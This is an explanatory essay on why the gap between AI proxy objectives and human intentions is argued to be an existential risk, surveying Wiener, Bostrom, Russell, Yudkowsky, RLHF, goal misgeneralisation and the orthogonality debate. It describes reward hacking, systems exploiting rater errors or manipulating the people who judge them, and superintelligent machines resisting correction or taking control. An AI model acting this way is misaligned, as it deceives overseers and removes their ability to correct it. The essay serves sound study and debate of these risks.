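# Why the gap between what machines are told and what people want is argued to be an existential risk

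## The claim and the chain of reasoning behind it

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make machines pursue what people want. Some alignment researchers argue that if a capable enough machine follows the letter of its instructions instead of what people meant by them, it could cause human extinction or leave people permanently without control over the future.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell summarised this view for general readers in 2022, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She starts with the Symbolics Lisp Machine on which she learned to program. After an error, she could type the command "DWIM", for "Do What I Mean", and the machine would try to work out what she had intended. It succeeded surprisingly often. Mitchell describes alignment as a more modern version of the same problem. One of her examples is a Roomba, a robot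 vacuum cleaner, whose owner wanted it to stop bumping into the furniture. He connected it to a neural network (a program that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules) that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba began driving backwards. Mitchell reports that alignment researchers see a more serious danger in such stories, and believe that machines' "inability to discern what we really want them to do is an existential risk".

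That one-sentence summary is fair, but it combines several positions. The claim concerns machines much more capable than the backwards Roomba and, for most of its proponents, more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the view prominent, expects that a very capable machine would discern what people wanted perfectly well and pursue its assigned goal regardless, so "inability to discern" doesn't quite describe the worry. Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) calls a loss of control "almost inevitable" under the design approach behind nearly all current AI systems, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that researchers disagree considerably about how likely it is. They also disagree about whether this danger ranks first. Mitchell cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's distinction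 between an "Orthodox" wing, which worries almost entirely about AI that deceives and destroys people, and a "Reform" wing, which worries at least as much about people using powerful AI as a weapon. Mitchell herself questions whether intelligence could be separated from goals and values in the way the argument supposes.

### From Wiener to Russell

The worry is older than the research field. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in. The checkers programs of his day could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener did not think a machine had to be more intelligent than its makers to be dangerous. Speed could be enough, since people might understand what the machine was doing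 only long after it had finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that has learned from war games and decides when to push the button in a nuclear-age war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may well secure "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival.

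Wiener illustrated the general pattern with folklore about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a factory's consolation payment for the death of his son. Wiener concluded that people had better make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". His warning applies where people cannot effectively interfere once the machine has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably. This condition matters because people who can interfere in time can limit the damage. For example, an owner who inspects his bottle factory every evening loses at most a day's bottles.

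Many writers now illustrate the problem with King Midas, who does not appear in Wiener's article. Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and found that this included his food and drink. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, grouped his story with those of the genie in the lamp and the sorcerer's apprentice as versions of one old story in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The Midas story illustrates that gap, but it fits the existential part of the claim less well, because in Ovid's telling the god relents and lets Midas undo the wish by washing in a river. Russell's later remark about genies, that the third wish is always to undo the first two, comes closer because it raises the question of what happens to someone who has no third wish.

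The best-known modern illustration comes from Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He describes a "superintelligence", an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In Bostrom's version, this happens because a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system. Paperclips are a deliberately arbitrary choice. The example depends on a goal that leaves out nearly everything people care about and a machine able to act on that goal at planetary scale.

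In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the general pattern "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains that the AI does what people ask, but in an unforeseen and destructive way, because that is the easiest way to satisfy the request. An AI asked to make people smile works directly on their facial muscles or their brain chemistry. In the companion example from Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us*, an AI asked to make people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. In the guide's account, Bostrom accepts that a machine this clever would know what people meant, but says its goal would still be to produce smiles. He classes such cases among the "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction and so allow no second attempt. These failures also presuppose a lot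 of engineering success, because a badly built machine would mostly just not work.

Russell's *If We Succeed* starts from Alan Turing's 1951 remark that at some stage people should expect machines to take control, and explains how that could happen. The machines pursue objectives that people have given them, and need no consciousness or ambitions of their own. Russell writes that a highly competent machine, combined with humans who have "an imperfect ability to specify human ...", is enough to assure catastrophe.

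Taken alone, that sentence is too strong. Nobody can specify preferences perfectly, so it would count against every highly competent machine anyone could build. Russell's full argument is narrower and concerns machines that pursue a fixed objective in the open world, outside the laboratory or the game of Go, and that may take pre-emptive steps to make sure they achieve it. He thinks a machine built to remain uncertain about what people want would behave differently, and would generally let them switch it off. So his claim is about one way of building AI, the one he says almost everyone uses.

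### Objectives, rewards and human feedback

In this literature, an objective is the standard a system uses to choose between courses of action. For example, a route planner searches for the shortest route, and a chess program searches for moves that lead to a win. Russell calls this approach the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

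The objective is often a reward, a number that some rule assigns to what happens. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out various behaviours, and training makes those that bring more reward more likely in future. A program that learns an Atari game this way can use the game's score as its reward. Outside games there is usually no such score, so someone has to supply one, and it may not match what people want. The *intended objective* is what the people who build or instruct a system actually want from it, including everything they never think to say. The *proxy objective* is the instruction, reward or score the system gets instead. Any difference between the two is *misspecification*. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh gave Quanta Magazine a small example in 2020. When people are asked what they want from a self-driving car, they say it should avoid collisions. But when driving in San Francisco,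 she has often sat behind a self-driving car that has stalled in the street to avoid hitting something like a plastic bag in the wind. The proxy objective, avoiding collisions, left out that people also want to get somewhere.

Marklund and colleagues put this relation into symbols. Write $r^*$ for the true reward, which scores outcomes by what the designer really prefers, and $\hat r$ for the proxy reward. A capable agent learns how its environment works and then adopts the policy (the rule that governs how it acts) with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer lives with whatever true reward comes out. Simplified a little:

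$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid \pi], \qquad \hat V = \mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat\pi].$$

The value on the right depends on $r^*$, but the search on the left uses only $\hat r$, so $r^*$ affects the search only through the information about it that the designer put into $\hat r$. Most of the technical argument is about how low $\hat V$ can fall when that information is incomplete and the search is good.

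For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or moving gracefully, nobody can write down a usable $\hat r$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Developers train a neural network to predict which of two outputs a person would pick, and they derive a reward function from its predictions. They then use reinforcement learning to train the system to score highly on that reward. Mitchell mentions robots that learned to do backflips this way, with people watching short clips of a robot's attempts and choosing the one that looked best. Developers use the same method on language models, with written answers in place of clips.

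RLHF gives a much richer proxy than a hand-written rule, but it is still a proxy. The system trains against a network's estimate of what people would choose, and what people choose from a short clip may differ from what they want. Developers can also derive rewards from a "constitution", a written set of principles for how the system should behave, or combine several methods. Marklund and colleagues intend their results to cover all these methods.

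"The system's objective" can mean either the reward used to train it or the goal it learns to pursue, and the two may differ. Training shapes a system by rewarding its behaviour, and the system may learn a goal that happens to match the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. A developer could therefore, in principle, write a perfect reward and still end up with a machine that pursues something else.

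### Bad, catastrophic and existential

Almost any machine falls short of the best result anyone could imagine from it, and that alone is no cause for alarm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that theoretical work on misspecification often measures results against the optimum, and so cannot distinguish a slightly disappointing machine from a ruinous one. They first compare the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the machine. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves its owner worse off than having no robot would, so the result is harmful, but hardly catastrophic.

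The difference between harm and catastrophe is one of degree. People have long arranged the world to suit themselves, with houses, crops, medicine and power grids, and the paper counts a machine's results as catastrophic to the extent that they undo this kind of benefit. The scale ends at a world whose condition bears no relation to what people prefer. That is still better than the worst possible world, which only a malicious agent would aim at. The paper compares this to people clearing a rainforest. They don't set out to hurt the animals, which would fare worse under someone who did, but the animals still lose their habitat.

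A catastrophe in this sense can be local. One running example in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is an AI agent that writes and maintains an energy grid's software. If it wrecked the grid, a region might suffer terribly while people elsewhere sent engineers and generators. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including its control over its own future. It has to be permanent, but it does not have to involve extinction. Bostrom describes a "false utopia" that looks desirable to people today but in which things essential to human flourishing have irreversibly disappeared.

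Most of the failures on record are far from catastrophic. *Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that defeats the intended one, and the backwards Roomba is a textbook case. Marklund and colleagues, who argue for the catastrophic conclusion, acknowledge that most examples in the earlier literature are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. The Roomba's owner, for example, could have added a penalty for collisions at the back. An argument from such cases to extinction therefore needs further steps.

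### The argument in five steps

The writers above put the reasoning in different ways and tend to leave parts of it implicit. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. **The proxy differs from what people intend.** The objective that a machine actually pursues is not quite the one its makers had in mind.
2. **Understanding the difference does not by itself remove it.** A machine can have an accurate picture of what people meant and still act on its proxy objective.
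3. **Optimisation widens it.** The harder and more capably a system searches for whatever scores highest on the proxy, the further its results tend to depart from the intended ones.
4. **Past some level of capability, the loss is catastrophic.** A strong enough search no longer ends in a silly or second-rate result. It undoes much of what people value.
5. **Nobody corrects the mistake in time.** People fail to notice, or cannot agree to act, or the machine prevents them, and the loss becomes permanent.

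The steps are different kinds of claim and need different kinds of evidence. Step 1 is largely empirical, because one can compare a system's reward with what the system does. It is also partly conceptual, since Russell holds that even careful engineers have very little chance of completely specifying human objectives for a machine operating in the real world.

Step 2 rests mainly on the conceptual point that knowing what someone wants is different from being motivated to provide it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises this point to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. This establishes only that a machine could understand what people want without pursuing it. Experiments can provide evidence on whether the machines companies actually train would use their understanding of people to do what people mean.

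For step 3, a mathematical proof can show that more optimisation makes the true result worse under certain conditions, but only observation can show whether a given system meets those conditions.

Direct evidence runs out at step 4, because nobody has yet seen a misspecified objective cause a catastrophe on this scale. The case therefore rests on formal models and judgements about what future systems will be able to do. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the danger comes from competence. A robot running an untrained network just falls over, whereas one that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective can rearrange its surroundings. Whether the real world resembles the model closely enough cannot be determined from the model itself.

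Step 5 is a forecast about both machines and people. The forecast about machines depends on whether staying in operation and gaining resources would serve nearly any goal, which would give a system reason to resist correction. The forecast about people depends on how quickly developers notice that something is wrong and how much they would lose by stopping. Step 5 is a modern version of Wiener's condition, which Russell's one-sentence summary omits.

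The argument needs all five steps. Without step 1, there is no gap to worry about. If step 2 fails, a clever machine works out what people meant and does that, as a very good DWIM command would. If step 3 fails, optimisation does not widen the gap, and more capable systems make small mistakes as the Roomba did. If step 4 fails, the gap widens but stops short of catastrophe, and people face a string of expensive accidents. If step 5 fails, people repair the objective and carry on, much as engineers do today.

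The argument requires all five steps to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any single step. As an illustration, if someone gives each step a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier steps hold, the whole argument has a probability of about 33%. At 95% a step it is about 77%, and at 50% it is about 3%. Two people can therefore differ moderately over each step and still be far apart on the conclusion, which may account for some of the disagreement among researchers. Each probability must assume the earlier steps because the steps are related: the capability that drives the third also drives the fourth and probably the fifth. Anyone who multiplies five separate first impressions is therefore likely to get a number that is too low. The steps also need to hold together for only one sufficiently capable system, not for every system built.

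Breaking any one step would still block this route to catastrophe, but other dangers would remain. Aaronson's "Reform" worry, that people will use powerful AI as a weapon, would apply even to a machine that did exactly what its owner meant.

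## Why stated objectives differ from what people want

A developer can give a machine a goal by writing it down, letting the machine infer it from people's behavior, or having people grade what the machine does. Each method can leave out part of what people want. Even when the reward captures what people want, a machine may learn to pursue something else. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may do little for the others.

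### Unstated wishes

The best-known illustration of an incomplete goal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. This person has an Outcome Pump, a time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the centre.

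If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user wanted her alive, healthy and not traumatised, and would rather the family dog survived too. Yudkowsky explains that "get my mother out" sounds safe because a human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, so the user doesn't think to forbid it. Each fix adds the user's judgement about one more possible future. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality.

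The story depends on more than the missing values, as the arithmetic of the device makes clear. If an outcome $x$ would ordinarily have probability $p(x)$, and the device resets time with probability $r(x)$ when it sees $x$, then the user ends up with

$$P(x) \propto p(x)\,\bigl(1 - r(x)\bigr).$$

If the device has a 99% chance of resetting on heads and a 1% chance on tails, a fair coin ends up tails 99 times as often as heads. If firefighters had a one-in-ten chance of getting the mother out, and an explosion had a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her out, the settings would have to favour the explosion by a factor of more than 100,000 to make it the more likely result. A slight preference for "further away" would mostly produce ordinary rescues, so the omission does the most harm when the device strongly favours distance.

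Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), that there is more than one human value whose omission alone would make the future worthless, though he doesn't say this of every value. For example, a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had actually done so.

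Whether he is right depends on how the parts of value combine. If they multiply, so that $V = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_n$, a zero anywhere makes the total zero. If they add up, losing one of ten equal parts removes a tenth of the total. Multiplication seems right for some parts, since a universe with no conscious beings plausibly has no value whatever else it contains. It is less obviously right for boredom. The essay relies on the reader's judgement about such cases, and readers differed. In the discussion beneath it, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the conclusion. Another commenter agreed that relentless optimisation of a slightly wrong value function would probably give a dull universe, but thought this possible only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage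 over everything else. The 2009 claim is a thought experiment, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) has since proved theorems about when this kind of loss occurs.

Omission is also a familiar problem in economics and law. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world. People can't foresee every state, drafting costs money, and courts can't verify everything that matters, so real contracts have gaps. For example, a contract might say "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200", but neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. The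 same limits apply to people who design rewards, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to assign each one a reward.

Businesses still manage with incomplete contracts because courts, customs and people's consciences supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that moves boxes across a room. After its developers deploy it, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward depends only on boxes and it has no implied terms to follow. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel bad.

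Adding a rule about vases would not help much, because the right choice depends on the situation. The boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They propose building machines that can look up and apply those norms as the worker does. A modern language model can often say what the worker would do, but nothing in the robot's reward depends on that answer.

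### Inferring preferences from behaviour

If people can't list everything they want, perhaps a machine could learn it by watching them. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm observes behaviour and works backwards to the reward that would explain it. This is much harder because people make mistakes, often the same ones repeatedly. The algorithm has to separate what someone wants from how they go wrong in pursuing it.

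Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle what an irrational agent prefers. They give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Only the two remaining tens would beat her hand. Bob is unlikely to hold them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands.

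Alice may call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob almost certainly has the weaker hand. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. She then calls because she has judged from his confidence that he holds the tens and will beat her. These aims are opposites, but each leads to the same call when combined with a different way of judging Bob's hand.

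The general proof treats a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what they want, and a *planner* $p$, which turns what they want into behaviour and includes all their biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward at all can fit any policy, because one can always propose a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ regardless. Opposite rewards can fit too. Define a reversed planner $-p$ that does with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

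$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Someone who pursues a goal competently therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always acts against that aim. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. An observer could infer Alice's aims from a hand in which she knew Bob's cards only by assuming that she acts in line with her aims when she knows the facts.

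When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as the theory that a person wants nothing and happens to behave as they do. A realistic account of human error would be long and detailed, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that preferring simpler explanations would count against it.

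This doesn't make human preferences unknowable. People judge what others want every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to err. They call these "normative assumptions" and think developers will have to build some of them into machines. Developers would then have to specify how people err instead of specifying the goal, and a mistake there can do similar damage.

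Developers already make such an assumption. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, *Boltzmann rationality*, under which a person makes choice $c$ with probability

$$P(c) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\bigr).$$

Here $U$ is how much the person values the result. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves every probability unchanged, as in the poker example, so the developers rule out the reversed reading by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, which seems reasonable. The assumption that mistakes are random noise is weaker, because many mistakes are systematic. For example, someone who forgets every month to cancel a gym membership would appear to value it.

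### Rewarding approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose between outputs directly, so developers don't have to interpret everyday behaviour. But raters can judge only what they see, so training rewards the system for getting their approval.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an analogous case from economics, an auto repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair. The owner can easily count repairs but can't as easily tell whether the cars needed them, so the mechanics have an incentive to mislead customers about what needs fixing. Customer ratings wouldn't necessarily help, since a customer who believed the mechanic might be happy with new brakes the car didn't need.

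Someone who rates a language model's answers is in the customer's position whenever they can't check them. Suppose one answer to a medical question is correct but hesitant, and another is confident, well organised and wrong. A rater with two minutes and no medical training may well prefer the second. Write $v(x)$ for how good an output is and $e(x)$ for the rater's error in judging it. The reward that developers learn from the ratings is then roughly

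$$\hat r(x) = v(x) + e(x).$$

A system trained on human ratings gains as much from increasing the error in those ratings as from increasing the quality of its output. Random errors would mostly average out over many raters, but errors that raters share, such as a weakness for confident prose, remain in the reward.

A system that can influence people may also change what they approve of. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that show people manipulative adverts and then treat the resulting purchases as evidence that people really like the products. Such a system can alter the human judgement that was supposed to correct it.

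How much this matters depends on how much of the result raters can see. Someone who watches a simulated robot do a backflip sees nearly everything that counts, so their approval is a good proxy. When raters see only part of the result, rewarding what they can measure may draw effort away from what they can't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom showing that it can be better to weaken such rewards. Their example is paying teachers a fixed salary instead of paying them by test scores. For an AI developer, this could mean accepting a system that scores worse on the company's own tests.

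### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Omission, inference and feedback all produce a faulty proxy objective, but goal misgeneralisation can occur without one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses a simple video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth nothing, so the reward is correct if the aim is to collect the coin.

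Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably across many different levels. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dealt competently with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which in training always earned the same reward as getting the coin, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

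In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only ever moves or jumps to the right got the coin almost as often, in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking the coin. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

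The agent in CoinRun keeps its skills but puts them to the wrong use, which can be worse than losing them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and learned to do so alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and lost points at one sphere after another, although it could observe its own losses. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would usually have scored 0 or 1, much better than the agent that competently followed the wrong bot. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving a system's ability to predict the results of its actions would normally make it more reliable, but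 if its goal is wrong, this may just help it pursue that goal more effectively.

Shah and colleagues found a milder example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten sums, each with two unknown quantities, along with conversations in which the computer asked for the missing values before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" The examples fitted the rules "ask for any value you don't know" and "ask at least one question first" equally well.

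The CoinRun failure can fairly be blamed on the choice of training levels, since the experimenters gave the agent a perfect coincidence and then removed it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result, so training on more varied levels is good advice when developers know which coincidence to break. Langosco and colleagues knew because they had created it, but someone training a system for the real world has to guess. An imperfect coincidence can also mislead an agent. In a maze game, the researchers trained agents to find cheese that was always near the top right corner but not always in it. The agents kept relying on location until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

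"Goal" is also a loose word for what the CoinRun agent had. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour and don't claim that the system represents a goal internally or desires anything. The CoinRun experiment dates from 2021 and used small networks, so it can't show how often the large models of 2026 learn the wrong goal. It does show that a system trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal.

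That result changed what many researchers in this debate were worried about. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump and a genie that grants wishes literally both do exactly what the user specifies, so the hard part of using them is finding the right wish. A neural network isn't given its goal directly. It is trained, and many different goals could produce the behaviour that training rewards. Which of them the network acquires depends partly on which is easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced people who care more about things like food and love.

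On this view, even a team that had written down the perfect goal would not know how to make a machine pursue it. CoinRun illustrates the problem with a very simple goal, "get the coin". Shah and colleagues noted in 2022 that much earlier work had assumed an incorrect specification, and they presented goal misgeneralisation as another way for a system to acquire an unintended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that misspecification and misgeneralisation can also occur together. In a note added to his essay in 2024, Yudkowsky explains that its point was always how much detail one would have to get a machine to value. That detail would compound the problem of instilling a goal, because there would be more to instil.

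MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the much stronger claim that superintelligent AI "is very likely to pursue the *wrong* goals", and it predicts human extinction given the field's current understanding and methods. The CoinRun results can't support "very likely", because small changes to the training levels made such a difference.

### Is there one thing that people want?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute that what people want is a definite thing, as those who describe a gap between it and a machine's objective seem to assume. They criticise what they call the *preferentist* approach, in which researchers treat a person as trying to satisfy a set of preferences, represent those preferences as a single score, and build AI to maximise that score or some combination of many people's scores.

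Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's values may not fit on a single scale. Suppose someone has to choose between a job abroad and staying near an ageing parent, and can't rank either above the other. A utility function would have to give the two options equal scores. Adding £500 to the salary should then decide the matter in favour of the job, but for most people it wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and between settings. Combining many people's preferences adds further difficulties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economics to argue that any coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, so some people will disagree with the result.

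Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those norms.

This criticism damages the mathematics of the argument more than its conclusion. Marklund and colleagues' model includes a true reward $r^*$. If no such function exists, the distance between it and the proxy has no exact meaning, and algorithms that try to infer it cannot succeed. But a fixed score is even less likely to match what people want if their wants are incomplete and changeable, so the criticism strengthens the first step of the argument, that the proxy differs from what people intend. People can also recognise extinction as a catastrophe without a complete theory of human preferences.

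It does weaken Yudkowsky's claim that only an entire human morality would be a safe wish. A system that prepares tax returns could follow the norms of a good accountant, a far smaller target that professional bodies already write down, teach and enforce. Developers would still have to get the system to adopt those norms, and a system that had learned only to satisfy the auditors would look much the same until it faced a return they couldn't check.

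## Whether a machine that understands people would do what they mean

A very capable machine would likely notice when its proxy objective differs from what people meant. To endanger humanity, it would have to predict what people do, find weaknesses in their defences and probably persuade some of them to help it. A machine that understood people this well would almost certainly see that those who asked it for paperclips did not want the whole world turned into them.

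Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, raised this objection to a related scenario, in which a machine told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that a machine too confused to tell the drip from what people meant by pleasure would be just as confused about everything else, including which end of a weapon to point at its enemy, and so would never have become powerful.

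The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He doubts that a machine intelligent enough to rewire human brains would misunderstand the plain meaning of a request. In his view, balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. He also doubts that engineers brilliant enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. That second doubt concerns a separate step of the argument, whether people would correct a mistake in time.

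Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine, doubts that a machine could surpass people at every cognitive task yet lack their common sense and have no goals until someone inserts them. Most discussions describe such a machine, she writes, but she finds no support for it in psychology or neuroscience. In people, intelligence is tied to goals, values, a sense of self and a particular social and cultural environment. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through its own upbringing.

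Mitchell's evidence comes from humans, and machines may work differently. Even if she is right, that isn't obviously reassuring, because developers would be unable to insert good goals as well as bad ones. They would have to shape the machine's goals as it developed, and might learn whether they had succeeded only once it was fully developed. Her objection weakens the paperclip story much more than it weakens the worry that machines will end up with goals nobody intended.

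### Knowing without caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the standard reply in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagines someone who wishes for his values to be fulfilled and finds himself in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that this can't have happened, because a superintelligent genie can't be too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and nobody built it to hate him. He has overlooked the possibility that the genie understands the wish perfectly but has other aims.

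People often understand what others want and act against it anyway. A telephone fraudster usually understands very well what a pensioner wants and fears, and uses this to talk her out of her savings. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a commenter attributes to Yudkowsky the view that a machine could behave the same way. It could put people on a dopamine drip, listen to their protests and recognise that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, yet carry on because nobody programmed it to do what its programmers want.

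Bensinger argues that programmers can't simply tell a machine to make paperclips in the way its owner means, because the program they write at the start, which he calls the seed, isn't yet clever enough to understand that instruction. They therefore have to supply a cruder criterion for what the owner means. If they get it slightly wrong, the mistake stays in place as the machine improves itself. The machine eventually understands the error better than they do, but it still uses the faulty criterion to decide whether to correct the error. The programmers also can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write the seed, because they need the seed to create it.

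This reply shows that understanding people wouldn't be enough to make a machine safe, but it doesn't show that the machine's aims would differ from theirs. The argument about timing also depends on developers setting a machine's goal before the machine can understand them.

### The orthogonality thesis and its critics

Bensinger's distinction depends on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). The philosopher Leonard Dung explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the thesis uses "intelligence" in an instrumental sense, as the ability to attain whatever goals one has. On that definition the thesis is hard to deny, because being good at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals to pursue.

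But the thesis concerns possible agents, whereas the existential argument needs a claim about the agents that companies are likely to build. Let $B$ be the set of final goals whose pursuit would be disastrous, and $T$ the way developers actually train their systems. What matters is how large this probability is for a system's goal $g$:

$$P(g \in B \mid \text{high intelligence},\, T).$$

The chance that a machine would understand people but not do what they mean could be tiny, even if every combination of intelligence and goal were possible. Similarly, bakers could make every cake with salt instead of sugar, but they rarely do.

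The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) suspect that the existential argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its proponents describe a superintelligence as better than people at every kind of thinking when they argue that it could overpower us, but as good at reaching the goals it already has when they argue that it might devote itself to paperclips. People can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, so a machine that was better at every kind of thinking could ask this too, and would presumably conclude that paperclips aren't worth destroying a planet for. According to Dung, Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis in some senses of "intelligence" but think it false in the sense that the existential argument requires.

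Dung replies that having an ability doesn't give a machine a motive to use it. A machine whose only final goal was paperclips might write the best ethics papers in the world. It could also consider adopting a better goal, but it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and there would nearly always be fewer. He also notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity if it were superior in a few strategically important areas. If so, the argument doesn't need a machine that is better at everything, and the charge that it uses two senses is much weaker.

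One difficulty is that people revise their final goals. Dung offers two answers. The proper human comparison may be with basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Alternatively, humans and AI systems may differ because developers set an AI's reward from outside, independently of its reasoning. The food example is open to doubt, since hunger strikers override the drive to eat for something they value more. Dung's paperclip machine also has a single final goal, separate from the rest of its thinking. A machine with several conflicting motives would have no such fixed standard, and how well it understood ethics might affect which goals it ended up with.

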